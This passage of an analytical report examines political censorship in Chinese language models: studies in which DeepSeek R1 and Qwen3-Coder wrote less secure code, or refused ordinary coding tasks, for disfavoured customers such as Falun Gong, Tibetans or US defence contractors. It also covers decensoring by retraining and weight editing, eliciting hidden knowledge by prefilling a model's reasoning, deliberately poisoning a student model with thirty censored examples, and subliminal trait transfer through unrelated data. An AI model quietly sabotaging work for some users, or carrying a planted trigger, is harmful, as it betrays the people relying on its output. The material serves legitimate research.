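Qwen3 completed the list with five rules, including keeping the answer positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism. The list stayed the same when Colville repeated the test. When he asked about China's human rights reputation, the new list included avoiding any direct reference to Western countries or their standards. He concluded that Alibaba had trained Qwen3 to promote a good image of China to foreigners, but wrote that the method was still being tested.

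These lists are weak evidence of what Alibaba did. Post-training does not normally leave behind a set of written rules that the model can retrieve. The forced opening also assumes the conclusion. It states that the model was fine-tuned on what to say about China, and any language model would produce a plausible continuation of that. Getting the same list several times shows only that this was the most likely continuation.

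Colville's comparison with other countries is more persuasive. When he replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, Qwen3 wrote that it should be neutral and objective. The leading sentence alone therefore does not produce a demand for praise.

But Qwen3 could also have learned from the web that people expect Chinese chatbots to praise China. R1 and MiniMax-M2.5, at least, can imitate a censored Chinese chatbot when asked to. One could check this by giving the same opening to Llama and to the base version of Qwen3. If they wrote the same rules for China, the list would be very weak evidence about Alibaba's post-training.

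The opening may also have affected the answer, because a model that has just written that it should avoid criticism will probably avoid it. StratnewsGlobal's *China’s AI Learns And Promotes The Party Line* quotes an answer about China's global image from Qwen3 Max, apparently without the forced opening. The answer was mostly favourable, but it began with the concession that China "faces challenges to its international reputation in some regions". This is only one answer, from the largest model in the series, but it suggests a slant rather than a rule against mentioning anything bad.

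In the test that Lingua Sinica described, Qwen was more evasive in English than in Chinese or Danish. Its English answer attributed negative opinion of China to "misinformation, misunderstanding or deliberate smearing". If state media in the training text were the main cause, the Chinese answer should have been closer to the official line than the English one. Post-training aimed at foreigners would better explain the English answer, but it wouldn't explain why the Danish answer was as open as the Chinese one.

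To test for a slant, researchers could ask Qwen and several American models about the reputations of 40 countries and compare the answers with opinion polls. If Qwen overstated China's popularity more than that of other unpopular countries, and the American models did not, that would be good evidence of a broad slant.

### Weaker code for disfavoured customers

Chinese content rules do not cover code security, so if a model writes worse code for Tibetans or the American military, its political training has probably affected more than its political answers. The three companies that have reported this effect all sell security or AI services, so their methods deserve a close look.

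CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of the full R1 without any service filter. The company gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied only a phrase about who the code was for. The phrase had 121 versions, including one with no customer, and R1 did every task five times with each version. Another language model graded the code for security. Its verdicts on vulnerable code were 91% accurate when checked against a human's ratings of 85 answers.

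R1's code was vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Chance alone would produce some increase of this kind, because R1 gave only 250 answers for each version of the phrase. Even if the phrases had no effect, the highest rate among the 120 versions would typically be about 25%. The better evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code, because chance increases would not cluster around subjects that Beijing dislikes.

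R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, which Western models almost never did. It often planned the program in detail in its reasoning and then replied that it could not help. The refusals are clearer evidence of spillover than the security scores, because the tasks were not political.

CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 into Llama. Naseh and colleagues found that the distilled models censored almost none of the prompts that R1 censored, so weaker code doesn't seem to depend on a model censoring its political answers. Llama itself might write worse code for some customers, but readers can't check this in CrowdStrike's published results, which give the Western models' vulnerability rates only for prompts that named no customer.

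CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that R1 learned to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected its work for them.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6. When the user appeared to work for the US government, the vulnerability score of Qwen3-Coder's code rose by 130%. It rose by 20% or less for DeepSeek and MiniMax, did not change for Kimi K2.5, and fell by 18% for Claude. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has to follow the same content rules as Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so Kimi's result is evidence against a simple link between those rules and vulnerable code. Booz Allen, a US government contractor that wants Chinese models banned from government work, says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

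### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a stricter test by the company Hirundo. Qwen3-Coder had to build a web service where people sign up, log in and store a secret. It built 190 versions for each customer, and software then attacked the running apps. Hirundo also altered the model's weights to remove its pro-government slant and repeated the test. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, gives the results:

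| Flaw and customers compared | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable: US defence contractor / Chinese defence contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Leaks other users' secrets: Hong Kong democracy group / neutral customer | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| Exploitable despite an instruction to write secure code: US defence contractor / neutral customer | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

On Hirundo's own set of 500 politically sensitive prompts, the share of censored or slanted answers fell from 46.6% to 4.0%.

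The gap between the American and Chinese contractors is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. With 190 apps for each, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. The evidence that the alteration closed the gap is weaker. The gap shrank by 10 points, but the interval runs from about −4 to 24, which includes zero. The Hong Kong result is firmer, with a change of 14 points and an interval from about 2 to 26.

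All these figures come from one programming task. The main flaw was that the apps checked whether a user had logged in, but not whether the secret belonged to that user. Qwen3-Coder may omit the second check more often for some customers and still treat all customers alike in other programs. Luria reports that the altered model built working apps as often as the original on ten other tasks, but that comparison did not test whether the code favoured some customers over others.

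Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using this model needs other safeguards. Routine scanning might not be enough, because a common code scanner flagged only two of 1,840 apps, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144.

Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, and Luria compares the original model to a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until something triggers it. But he doesn't commit to a cause, and the test can't show whether anyone at Alibaba intended the difference. Antipov reports that an independent check had cast doubt on the findings. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication and no response from the Qwen team by 1 November.

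According to Antipov, Hirundo says it altered the model without using programming tasks or customer descriptions. If so, changing Qwen3-Coder's political answers also changed its code, which is the best reason to think the two are connected. But the altered model also leaked fewer secrets for the neutral customer, so the alteration may have made its code safer in general. Hirundo could check this by altering another copy on a nonpolitical subject and running the same attacks.

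## Attempts to remove the censorship, from R1-1776 to 2026

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American AI search company Perplexity published R1-1776, an altered copy that would discuss Tiananmen and Taiwan. It is still the best-known decensored model, meaning a Chinese model that someone else has changed to answer politically sensitive questions. Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its search service, but its staff wrote that they could not do so "without first mitigating its bias and censorship", according to eWeek. They named the new model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

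One of Perplexity's own examples was a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, an American chip company that depends on Taiwanese factories. R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to the island. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis and listed export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks as possible Chinese retaliation.

### How Perplexity made R1-1776

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the process. Experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a program to recognise text about them in several languages and used it to collect 40,000 prompts, excluding any with personal information. The team then prepared a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning written out in R1's usual manner, and trained R1 on these prompts and answers.

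*Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, an article in The Decoder, reports that good answers were hard to find and that Perplexity has not disclosed where it got them or the accompanying reasoning. This is the release's most important omission. If an American chatbot wrote the answers, R1-1776 is partly a distilled American model and may have picked up more from that chatbot than facts about 1989. If R1 wrote them after some prompting, the facts were already in R1. Perplexity published the finished weights under a permissive licence, so outsiders can test the model, but they can't tell from the weights who wrote the training answers.

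The company tested R1-1776 on more than 1,000 prompts, using human and AI judges. The judges rated none of its answers as censored, compared with about 85% of R1's. The share was about 73% for DeepSeek-V3, 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for o3-mini and 0% for GPT-4o.

The V3 figure is far above the 13% that Naseh and colleagues found in English. Perplexity's prompts were in several languages, and its judges also looked for evasive answers, which could explain much of the difference. But if V3 censored nearly as much as R1, it is less certain that DeepSeek added most of R1's censorship between the two models.

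Perplexity's judges looked for evasion and what *R1 1776* calls "overly sanitized responses". An answer that confidently gave an invented death toll would be neither evasive nor sanitised, so a perfect score on this test doesn't mean that every answer was true.

R1-1776 seemed to reason almost as well as R1. On three of the four public benchmarks, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. The largest gap was on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition for high-school students, where R1-1776 scored 79.8% and R1 80.96%, a difference of about a third of a problem. However, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, which documents a rival model, reports a "significant regression" in R1-1776 on school mathematics problems in Chinese. Perplexity's training may therefore have done some damage that the four benchmarks did not detect.

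### Independent checks

China Media Project tried Perplexity's free version in March 2025. *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that this version handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than R1 in English, but that its Chinese answers had hardly changed. In Chinese, it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China "since ancient times", praised the Chinese government's record in Xinjiang, and blamed foreign criticism on ideological bias.

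Can Rager, an independent researcher, and David Bau's group at Northeastern University made a more systematic check in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler et al., 2025). A fixed list of questions can only reveal censorship on subjects that somebody thought to include, so they had the models supply the subjects.

Their program prompts a model about "a sensitive topic" and writes the start of its reasoning for it, for example that it remembers the full list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list. The program keeps up to ten items and removes any it already has. It then has the model write six requests about each new item and tests them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the program counts the item as forbidden and uses it to start another list.

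This separate refusal test makes the evidence stronger than in Colville's experiment on Qwen3, which borrowed the technique but relied on the list alone.

The researchers first tried the program on Tulu 3, an American model whose developers have published the examples that taught it to refuse. The program found 83% of the 36 known topics. Asking Tulu 3 directly what it would not discuss revealed 77% with fewer prompts, so the program offered little advantage. But with a DeepSeek model, direct questions revealed none of the political restrictions, while the program found refusals in eleven political categories, including Taiwan, human rights, protests and the COVID-19 pandemic. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused in none of the eleven.

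This DeepSeek model was the 70-billion-parameter version that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Llama 3.3, not the full R1. Its refusals are surprising, because Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the distilled models. Differences in the wording of the requests or in the numerical precision at which each team ran the model might explain the conflict.

The list also depends on the language of the test. Rager and Bau later used the technique on R1-0528, and China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) says it produced a completely different list of topics in Chinese. A company that removes everything on the English list could miss most of what the model refuses in Chinese.

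### Censorship that returned at lower precision

Rager and colleagues also tested two forms of Perplexity's decensored version of the 70-billion-parameter model. The original stores each weight in 16 bits. The other rounds each weight to 8 bits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run.

The 8-bit model refused topics in most political categories, including Taiwan and human rights, but not protests or subversive content. The 16-bit model refused none of these political topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit model left its reasoning empty and apologised, as R1 does. The 16-bit model described pro-democracy demonstrations by students, intellectuals and workers.

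A plausible reason is that further training usually moves each weight only slightly. Suppose rounding allows steps of 0.01, and that Perplexity's training moved a weight from 0.1000 to 0.1010. Both values round to 0.10, so the change disappears. In general, a weight that moves by a tenth of a step has about a nine in ten chance of rounding to the same value as before. The other one in ten jumps a full step, so the total change across billions of weights stays roughly right but becomes much noisier. The older censorship might survive this better if DeepSeek's training had changed the weights by larger amounts. (The numbers are invented, and the researchers did not test this explanation.)

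Whatever the mechanism, R1's old responses were evidently still in the weights after Perplexity's training. In this model, the decensoring looks like a thinner layer than DeepSeek's censorship, which some people describe as a thin layer over the facts.

The problem also affected Perplexity's API customers. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the API had been running a reduced-precision version, although the company had evaluated the full-precision one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

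The same fault might explain the Chinese answers that China Media Project got in March, if the free version also ran at reduced precision. But those answers followed the official line, while Rager and colleagues counted refusals, so a model that answered every question about Xinjiang with government slogans could pass their test. Checking this would require asking the full-precision model China Media Project's questions.

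### Later models

Other companies have since altered Chinese models by retraining, editing or both. To retrain a model, as Perplexity did, developers give it new questions and answers and adjust its weights until it responds in a similar way. Developers who edit a model look for the part of the network that produces the censorship and change it directly, without supplying new answers.

Microsoft retrained R1 on a much larger scale than Perplexity did. It trained its 2025 version, MAI-DS-R1, on about 350,000 examples in several languages on subjects that R1 handled badly, and on 110,000 examples about safety and declining requests. Microsoft says it used R1 itself to generate the reasoning and answers.

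Multiverse Computing, which sells software that compresses AI models, presented a version of R1 with 300 billion fewer parameters than the original's 671 billion in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025). The company says its compression method also let it find and delete the weights behind the political restrictions. It then retrained the compressed model to restore its accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether the deletion or the retraining removed the censorship.

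A month later, Multiverse Computing edited an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without new training data. Its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) says that the edited model behaves identically to the original on prompts that the original did not censor. The company published its test questions and code, so others can check this.

The two newest efforts both start from Qwen3.8-27B. Interpretic AI published its version on 31 October 2026 and described the method only as a "targeted weight edit", without a paper or code, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*. A week later, the American company Nous Research released Arete-27B, which it had retrained on answers from Inkling, an open model made by Thinking Machines. The company explained its choices in *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) and also published the training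 data. In an article for the news site MarkTechPost, Razzaq (2026) counts 29,236 training answers totaling about 53 million tokens.

| Model | Method | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1776 (Perplexity) | Retraining | Over 1,000 prompts in several languages | About 85% censored | None censored |
| MAI-DS-R1 (Microsoft) | Retraining | 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics R1 blocked | Chosen because R1 blocked them | 0.7% blocked |
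| Altered Qwen3.8-27B (Interpretic) | Editing | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 98 censored (86.7%) | 4 censored (3.5%) |
| Arete-27B (Nous Research) | Retraining | 803 prompts from English-language sources | 22% with propaganda | 0.9% with propaganda |

(Microsoft's page actually says that its model "blocked" 99.3% of the samples, but the context makes clear that it means "unblocked".)

The table omits Multiverse because its account of the compressed R1 gives sample answers but no score. According to fleahunter's *Researchers Modify DeepSeek R1 AI Model to Remove Censorship and Reduce Size*, the company used GPT-5 to judge the answers and says they were comparable to those of Western models.

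Every result in the table comes from the company that made the model, and the tests differ too much to show which method works best. Interpretic and Nous Research started from the same Qwen model, but Interpretic found that it censored 87% of answers, while Nous Research found propaganda in 22%. Interpretic asked in Chinese, using questions that Pan and Xu had written to be sensitive. Nous Research counted an answer as propaganda only if it adopted the Chinese state's account, so a plain refusal did not count.

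Nous Research also disclosed much more than Interpretic about how it scored the answers. Interpretic did not name the AI model that judged them or say whether a person checked any. Nous Research used Grok 4.7, without telling it which model had written each answer, and required it to quote the offending phrase whenever it reported propaganda. The company first graded 25 prompts by hand and revised the instructions three times where Grok's grades differed from the human ones.

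Altering a model is also only a temporary solution, because the work must be repeated whenever the Chinese developer releases a new one. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* says that no provider there has offered Microsoft's model since 12 December 2025. Altered models can also retain some of their original behavior. China Media Project tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance, according to Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*.

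### Framing changed more than facts

Nous Research scored facts separately from propaganda, which makes its results the most informative of the four. For each prompt, it took two to four facts from a published source and checked whether the answer stated them. The score runs from 0 to 5, and an answer that denies any of the facts gets 0.

| Model | Average fact score | Answers with propaganda |
|---|---|---|
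| Inkling (Arete's teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

Retraining closed about 97% of the gap between Qwen and Inkling on propaganda, but only 40% of the gap on facts. Razzaq reports that 216 of Arete's 803 answers still scored 0, compared with 359 for the original model. The improvement was largest on freedom of expression, where the share of answers with propaganda fell from 60% to 1% and the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44.

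A low fact score doesn't necessarily indicate censorship. Gemma, an American model, produced almost no propaganda but stated fewer of the facts than Arete did. A model of this size may not know what a particular statute says. GLM 5.3 had a slightly higher fact score than Arete but produced far more propaganda. A user who wants to know what happened and a user who wants to avoid the government's slant could reasonably choose different models.

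Arete did about as well as the original Qwen model on practical tasks. It scored 65.60% on Nous Research's own benchmark for agents, compared with 65.77% for Qwen, and 70% on a test of work in a computer terminal, compared with 67% for Qwen. Nous Research does not claim credit for the higher terminal score.

### Refusals of harmful requests

Chinese models also refuse to help people build weapons or commit fraud, and most people who want a decensored model would like to keep those refusals. An edit that targets refusal in general can weaken them along with the political ones.

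*Refusal Steering* showed with Qwen3 that a more selective edit is possible. Multiverse also says it did not change the safety behaviour of its compressed R1, but gives no figures.

Retraining offers a more direct remedy, because a developer can include examples of requests the model should still decline. Microsoft included 110,000 safety examples when it trained MAI-DS-R1. In Microsoft's test of 320 harmful requests, the model produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1-1776. The safety examples are probably the reason, though Microsoft did not test a version without them.

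### What the removals prove

The removals show that changing a model's political answers takes little training. Nous Research trained on about 53 million tokens, while Alibaba pretrained the earlier Qwen3 on 36 trillion, nearly 700,000 times as many. Any company with a moderate budget can do this without Alibaba's help or training data.

The low cost doesn't settle where the censorship came from, because a habit that is easy to remove can still date from pretraining.

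Retraining is also poor evidence that a model already knew the facts. Perplexity trained R1-1776 on 40,000 answers covering about 300 topics, and if its test covered the same topics, the model could have been repeating those answers. Nous Research removed training prompts that overlapped with its test, but not other prompts on the same subjects. A better experiment would leave a whole subject, such as the Great Leap Forward, out of the training and then ask the model about it.

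If R1 wrote the new answers for Microsoft's retraining, it must have been able to state the facts, unless Microsoft gave it source material. Rager and colleagues provide more direct evidence that no retraining was necessary. They show that starting a DeepSeek model's reasoning with "I know that" can be enough to get a detailed account of the 1989 protests.

Editing the weights should be the best test of what a model already knows, because an edit that uses no text about Tiananmen can't teach it what happened there. Interpretic's result would be strong evidence if the company had checked the answers for accuracy, but it counted only whether they were censored. The company warns that a substantive answer is not always correct, and *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* reports that a badly aimed edit of Qwen3.5-9B produced denials or propaganda instead of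 facts. The same write-up found that the base version of that model answered accurately on every Chinese political subject tested, which suggests that Alibaba added this model's censorship after pretraining.

The removals are weakest as evidence about broad state influence. Perplexity and Interpretic tested subjects that China censors, so their tests don't show whether the altered model still flatters China when asked about its reputation abroad. Arete's test is broader, covering education, the environment and the state's role in the economy, but its questions still concern China. Hirundo's edit of Qwen3-Coder is the main sign that removing political censorship can affect unrelated work.

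### Whether ordinary values changed too

If the American-like values and the political censorship are separate, removing the censorship should leave a model's views on divorce or corporal punishment unchanged. We found no before-and-after test of this for any decensored model. The published comparisons cover political answers, reasoning, practical tasks and harmful requests.

Nous Research comes closest to addressing values, since it set out to "reinforce Western values" and grouped its prompts into seven "value categories". But its test scores answers on facts and official framing, so a model could get a perfect score and still disapprove of casual sex.

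Researchers could easily run the missing test by giving the surveys from *Made-in China, Thinking in America* to the original Qwen3.8-27B, Interpretic's version and Arete. All three can be downloaded and share the same starting weights. If Arete's moral answers moved towards Inkling's and those of Interpretic's model did not change, the likely cause would be training on Inkling's answers rather than the loss of the censorship. If both moved in the same direction, the political training had probably been affecting moral answers as well. A fourth copy, retrained on Inkling's answers about cooking or gardening, would show how much of any change came from Inkling's general manner.

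A control experiment by Casademunt and colleagues gives some reason to expect at least a small change in Arete. Training Qwen on the general answers in Alpaca made it more truthful about censored subjects, so training on political answers might also affect moral ones. But Qwen was already close to American models on moral questions, so it may have had little room to change.

### Whether the result is neutral

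Critics object that training a model on answers a company has chosen only replaces one outlook with another and can't remove the model's bias. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *This model's censorship is insane*, one user wrote that "unbiased for you will mean biased for someone else".

China's state press makes a related argument about American research on Chinese models in general. Gao and Huang (2026) interviewed Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his team for the Global Times article *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*. Wang's team said that outside studies of Chinese open models have "a strong political function" because they make companies afraid to use the models, so no formal ban is needed. The team's main examples are security tests and accusations of distillation.

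The companies have an interest in the outcome because Multiverse sells its compression software and Perplexity used R1 in its own product. That is a good reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't affect whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989.

Perplexity came closest to replying when it described R1-1776 as a source of "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". By that standard, a model that denies the camps in Xinjiang is wrong in any country, and the company needs to get such facts right rather than balance an American outlook against a Chinese one.

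This works well for factual questions, which are common in most of the censored subjects. It works less well for questions such as whether Taiwan ought to be part of China. A model can accurately report who governs the island and what each side claims, but accuracy doesn't determine how much space each claim should get or which should come first.

In its scoring rules for Arete, Nous Research allows an answer to quote the official line if it identifies it as the Party's position. An answer that states all the facts but presents the official line as an equally valid account counts as propaganda. This is reasonable for the camps in Xinjiang, because treating a false denial as a respectable view would mislead the reader. But the test also has a category on the state and the free market, where informed people disagree about values as well as facts, and the same rule could penalise an answer there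 for being even-handed.

The choice of topics can also bias a model, even if every answer it is trained on is true. Perplexity's 300 topics were all censored in China. A model trained on thousands of frank answers about Beijing's failings, and none about Washington's, might become more willing to criticise China than other countries. Researchers could check by asking R1-1776 and R1 matched questions about several governments, for example about police killings of protesters, and comparing how directly they answer.

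Nous Research does not claim to be neutral. It writes that the leading AI companies share a very similar worldview and have all shown political bias, and that open weights are valuable because they let people shape models to their own values. By that reasoning, a Chinese, Indian or Brazilian group would have as much right as an American company to retrain the same Qwen model to suit itself. Nous also thanks Alibaba for supplying the model.

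## What passes from a teacher model to a student model

Nous Research gave Arete-27B its new political answers through distillation, by training Qwen on another model's replies. Companies also routinely distill their own models. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini ones this way, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate.

The developer chooses a set of prompts, collects the teacher's answers and adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable. Training lowers

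L = −Σ log p(y | x),

where the sum covers every chosen prompt x with the teacher's answer y, and p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer. This is the same calculation as in pretraining, applied to text the teacher wrote. A prompt outside the chosen set contributes nothing to L.

Suppose a teacher adds comments to its code 90% of the time and refuses 90% of questions about Tiananmen. The student adds comments 50% of the time and refuses 2% of those questions. The developer trains it on coding answers alone. If each habit is a simple yes-or-no choice, the average loss starts at 0.69 and reaches its minimum of 0.33 when the student comments its code 90% of the time. The refusal rate doesn't enter the calculation, so a student that refuses 2% of Tiananmen questions and one that refuses 90% get the same score. If the developer added some Tiananmen questions, a student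 that still refused only 2% would have an average loss of 3.52 on them, and training would push its refusal rate up. (The numbers are invented.)

The formula doesn't guarantee that the refusal rate stays at 2% after training on code. The same weights produce the code and the political answers, so training that improves the code can also change the political answers. Only experiments can show how often this happens. Chinese teacher models are useful for these experiments because their censorship is much easier to recognise in a student than a slight preference for individual choice.

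### The students DeepSeek made from R1

DeepSeek trained its six distilled Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1, but the models censored almost none of the prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected from R1. When they did censor one, they usually wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, before refusing or giving a stock answer. The researchers think the training examples may have included a few censored answers.

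*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports far more censorship in three of the same models. It tested them on 1,455 prompts that the Chinese government would probably object to and 513 harmful ones, such as requests for help with crimes.

| Distilled model | Sensitive prompts refused | Sensitive prompts with empty reasoning | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests with empty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
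| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 60% | 7% | 2% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 32% | 75% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 44% | 75% | 26% | 3% |

Some of the sensitive prompts came from a set that researchers had picked because Qwen2 refused them, so a student built on Qwen2.5 might refuse them without any influence from R1. The empty reasoning is much better evidence of transfer, because skipping the reasoning is characteristic of R1 and the students rarely did it on harmful requests. They probably learned it from R1's examples.

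Rager and colleagues found political refusals in the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. The original Llama did not have these refusals, which also suggests that some censorship passed from R1.

A line break may explain much of the conflict between the studies. These models mark the start of their reasoning, and a blank line straight after the mark usually means they will skip the reasoning. DeepSeek advises users to add a single line break after the mark, which makes the model reason. *Steering the CensorShip* supplied the mark without the line break. Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's advice on another setting, so they may have followed it here too. This could make a large difference, because when they started the full R1's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary, it gave full answers to 97.86% of the prompts it had censored.

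In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt and colleagues considered including the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. It told significantly fewer falsehoods than R1, possibly because Llama itself was uncensored, so they left it out. The students evidently took on some of R1's censorship, but not all of it. This would be expected if political questions made up a small part of the 800,000 examples, but DeepSeek has not published them.

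### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues also tried to transfer the censorship on purpose. They added 1 to 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. They then tested the student on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

With 30 added examples, about 3% of the total, the student censored 191 of the 200 answers. With ten examples, it censored 82%. Choosing the ten to cover different aspects of the subject raised the rate to 84.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing R1's official-line answers with one fixed refusal raised the rate to 98.5%. The researchers suggest that a reply is easier to memorise when it is always the same.

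The censorship did little damage to the student's other abilities. It solved 81.2% of 500 mathematics problems when its training included 30 censored examples, compared with 84.6% when trained on the reasoning examples alone and 77.0% before any of this training. Its score on difficult science questions was slightly higher with the censored examples than without them. A company that checked only benchmarks like these would not notice that its new model had stopped answering questions about Taiwan directly.

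As the researchers added more examples, the student also censored more answers on ten sensitive subjects other than Taiwan. It more often answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without writing any reasoning. The student had apparently learned to skip reasoning in general as well as what to say about Taiwan.

Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5 to follow Chinese content rules, so it is not an ideal student for this test. The thirty examples might have strengthened a response it already had. Repeating the experiment with Llama would show whether a model without that training learns to censor as quickly.

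### A finance model with a DeepSeek teacher

In July 2026, the San Francisco company CTGT tested the opposite case, in which the training examples contain nothing about China. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach finance to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, described the work in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted on the forum Hacker News under the username cgorlla.

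CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, each with one on a Chinese subject and one on a similar subject elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. The pairing helps separate political censorship from general caution, since a model that avoids all discussion of famines should do equally badly on both questions. Four AI judges from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched human scores for a sample of 96.

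On the main political questions, DeepSeek's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese subjects and their counterparts. Each student's gap was within one point of the gap in the model it started from. In an example from Semafor, DeepSeek was asked about detention camps for Uyghurs and said there was no evidence that they existed, while a student model said evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

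Several Hacker News readers thought the result was obvious, since they wouldn't expect finance problems to teach a model about Tiananmen. Gorlla replied that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that it was worth having data on something people had only assumed. His reply is reasonable, because some American officials and banks worry about this kind of use.

The training was also very light. CTGT's write-up, as one reader quoted it, lists 220 training prompts and 176 examples in which the student wrote its own attempt. The method adds a hint where the student's reasoning goes wrong, then trains the student on about the next 100 tokens. A student trained on millions of DeepSeek's answers would have far more chances to pick up other behaviors. The test also covers only one teacher and one type of student. Semafor notes that it doesn't establish why the censorship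 didn't transfer.

CTGT has an interest in the result because it sells distilled models, though these do not use Chinese ones. Gorlla says fear of inherited censorship has left regulated companies "stuck in paralysis". CTGT published its questions, scoring rules and code, and the weights of a smaller, 20-billion-parameter finance model. It offers the 120-billion-parameter students only through a web page that allows a few free questions. Outsiders can therefore run CTGT's test on other models, but they can't fully check its main result.

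The finance scores in Gorlla's post are also for models that learned from GPT-OSS itself, not from DeepSeek, so they don't show how much finance the DeepSeek-taught student learned. A student that learned very little from its teacher would be unlikely to pick up the teacher's politics.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Gorlla expected the result partly because of research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from unrelated training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait and trained a student on the numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

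This worked when the student started as a copy of the model the teacher came from, but not when the two started from independently set weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which is that when the student and teacher share a starting point, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction.

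A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ. On any prompt, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A training step that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and Δ is

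Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the prompt is about. With enough steps it may pick up the love of owls along with the numbers. If the two models started from different weights, their outputs differ for countless other reasons, and copying the teacher's numbers need not move the student towards owls.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues later found that the transfer of a trait depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Ignoring those positions in training removed most of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also pick up a trait related to its teacher's. In tests with colours, a student sometimes came to favour a colour related to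 its teacher's favourite.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student must start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued in August that they must, because otherwise the student cannot link the patterns in the teacher's numbers to the same trait. Tang and colleagues found weak exceptions two months later. They trained many students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how often a student favoured that animal more than all the comparison models, which had no such teacher.

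| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison model | Median increase for those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

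(The increase is in the probability that the student names the animal. Pythia and OLMo are small open models made for research.)

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it was rarer and much weaker in those cases. CTGT's two models came from different companies, so, based on this research, a few hundred finance examples should cause little or no hidden transfer.

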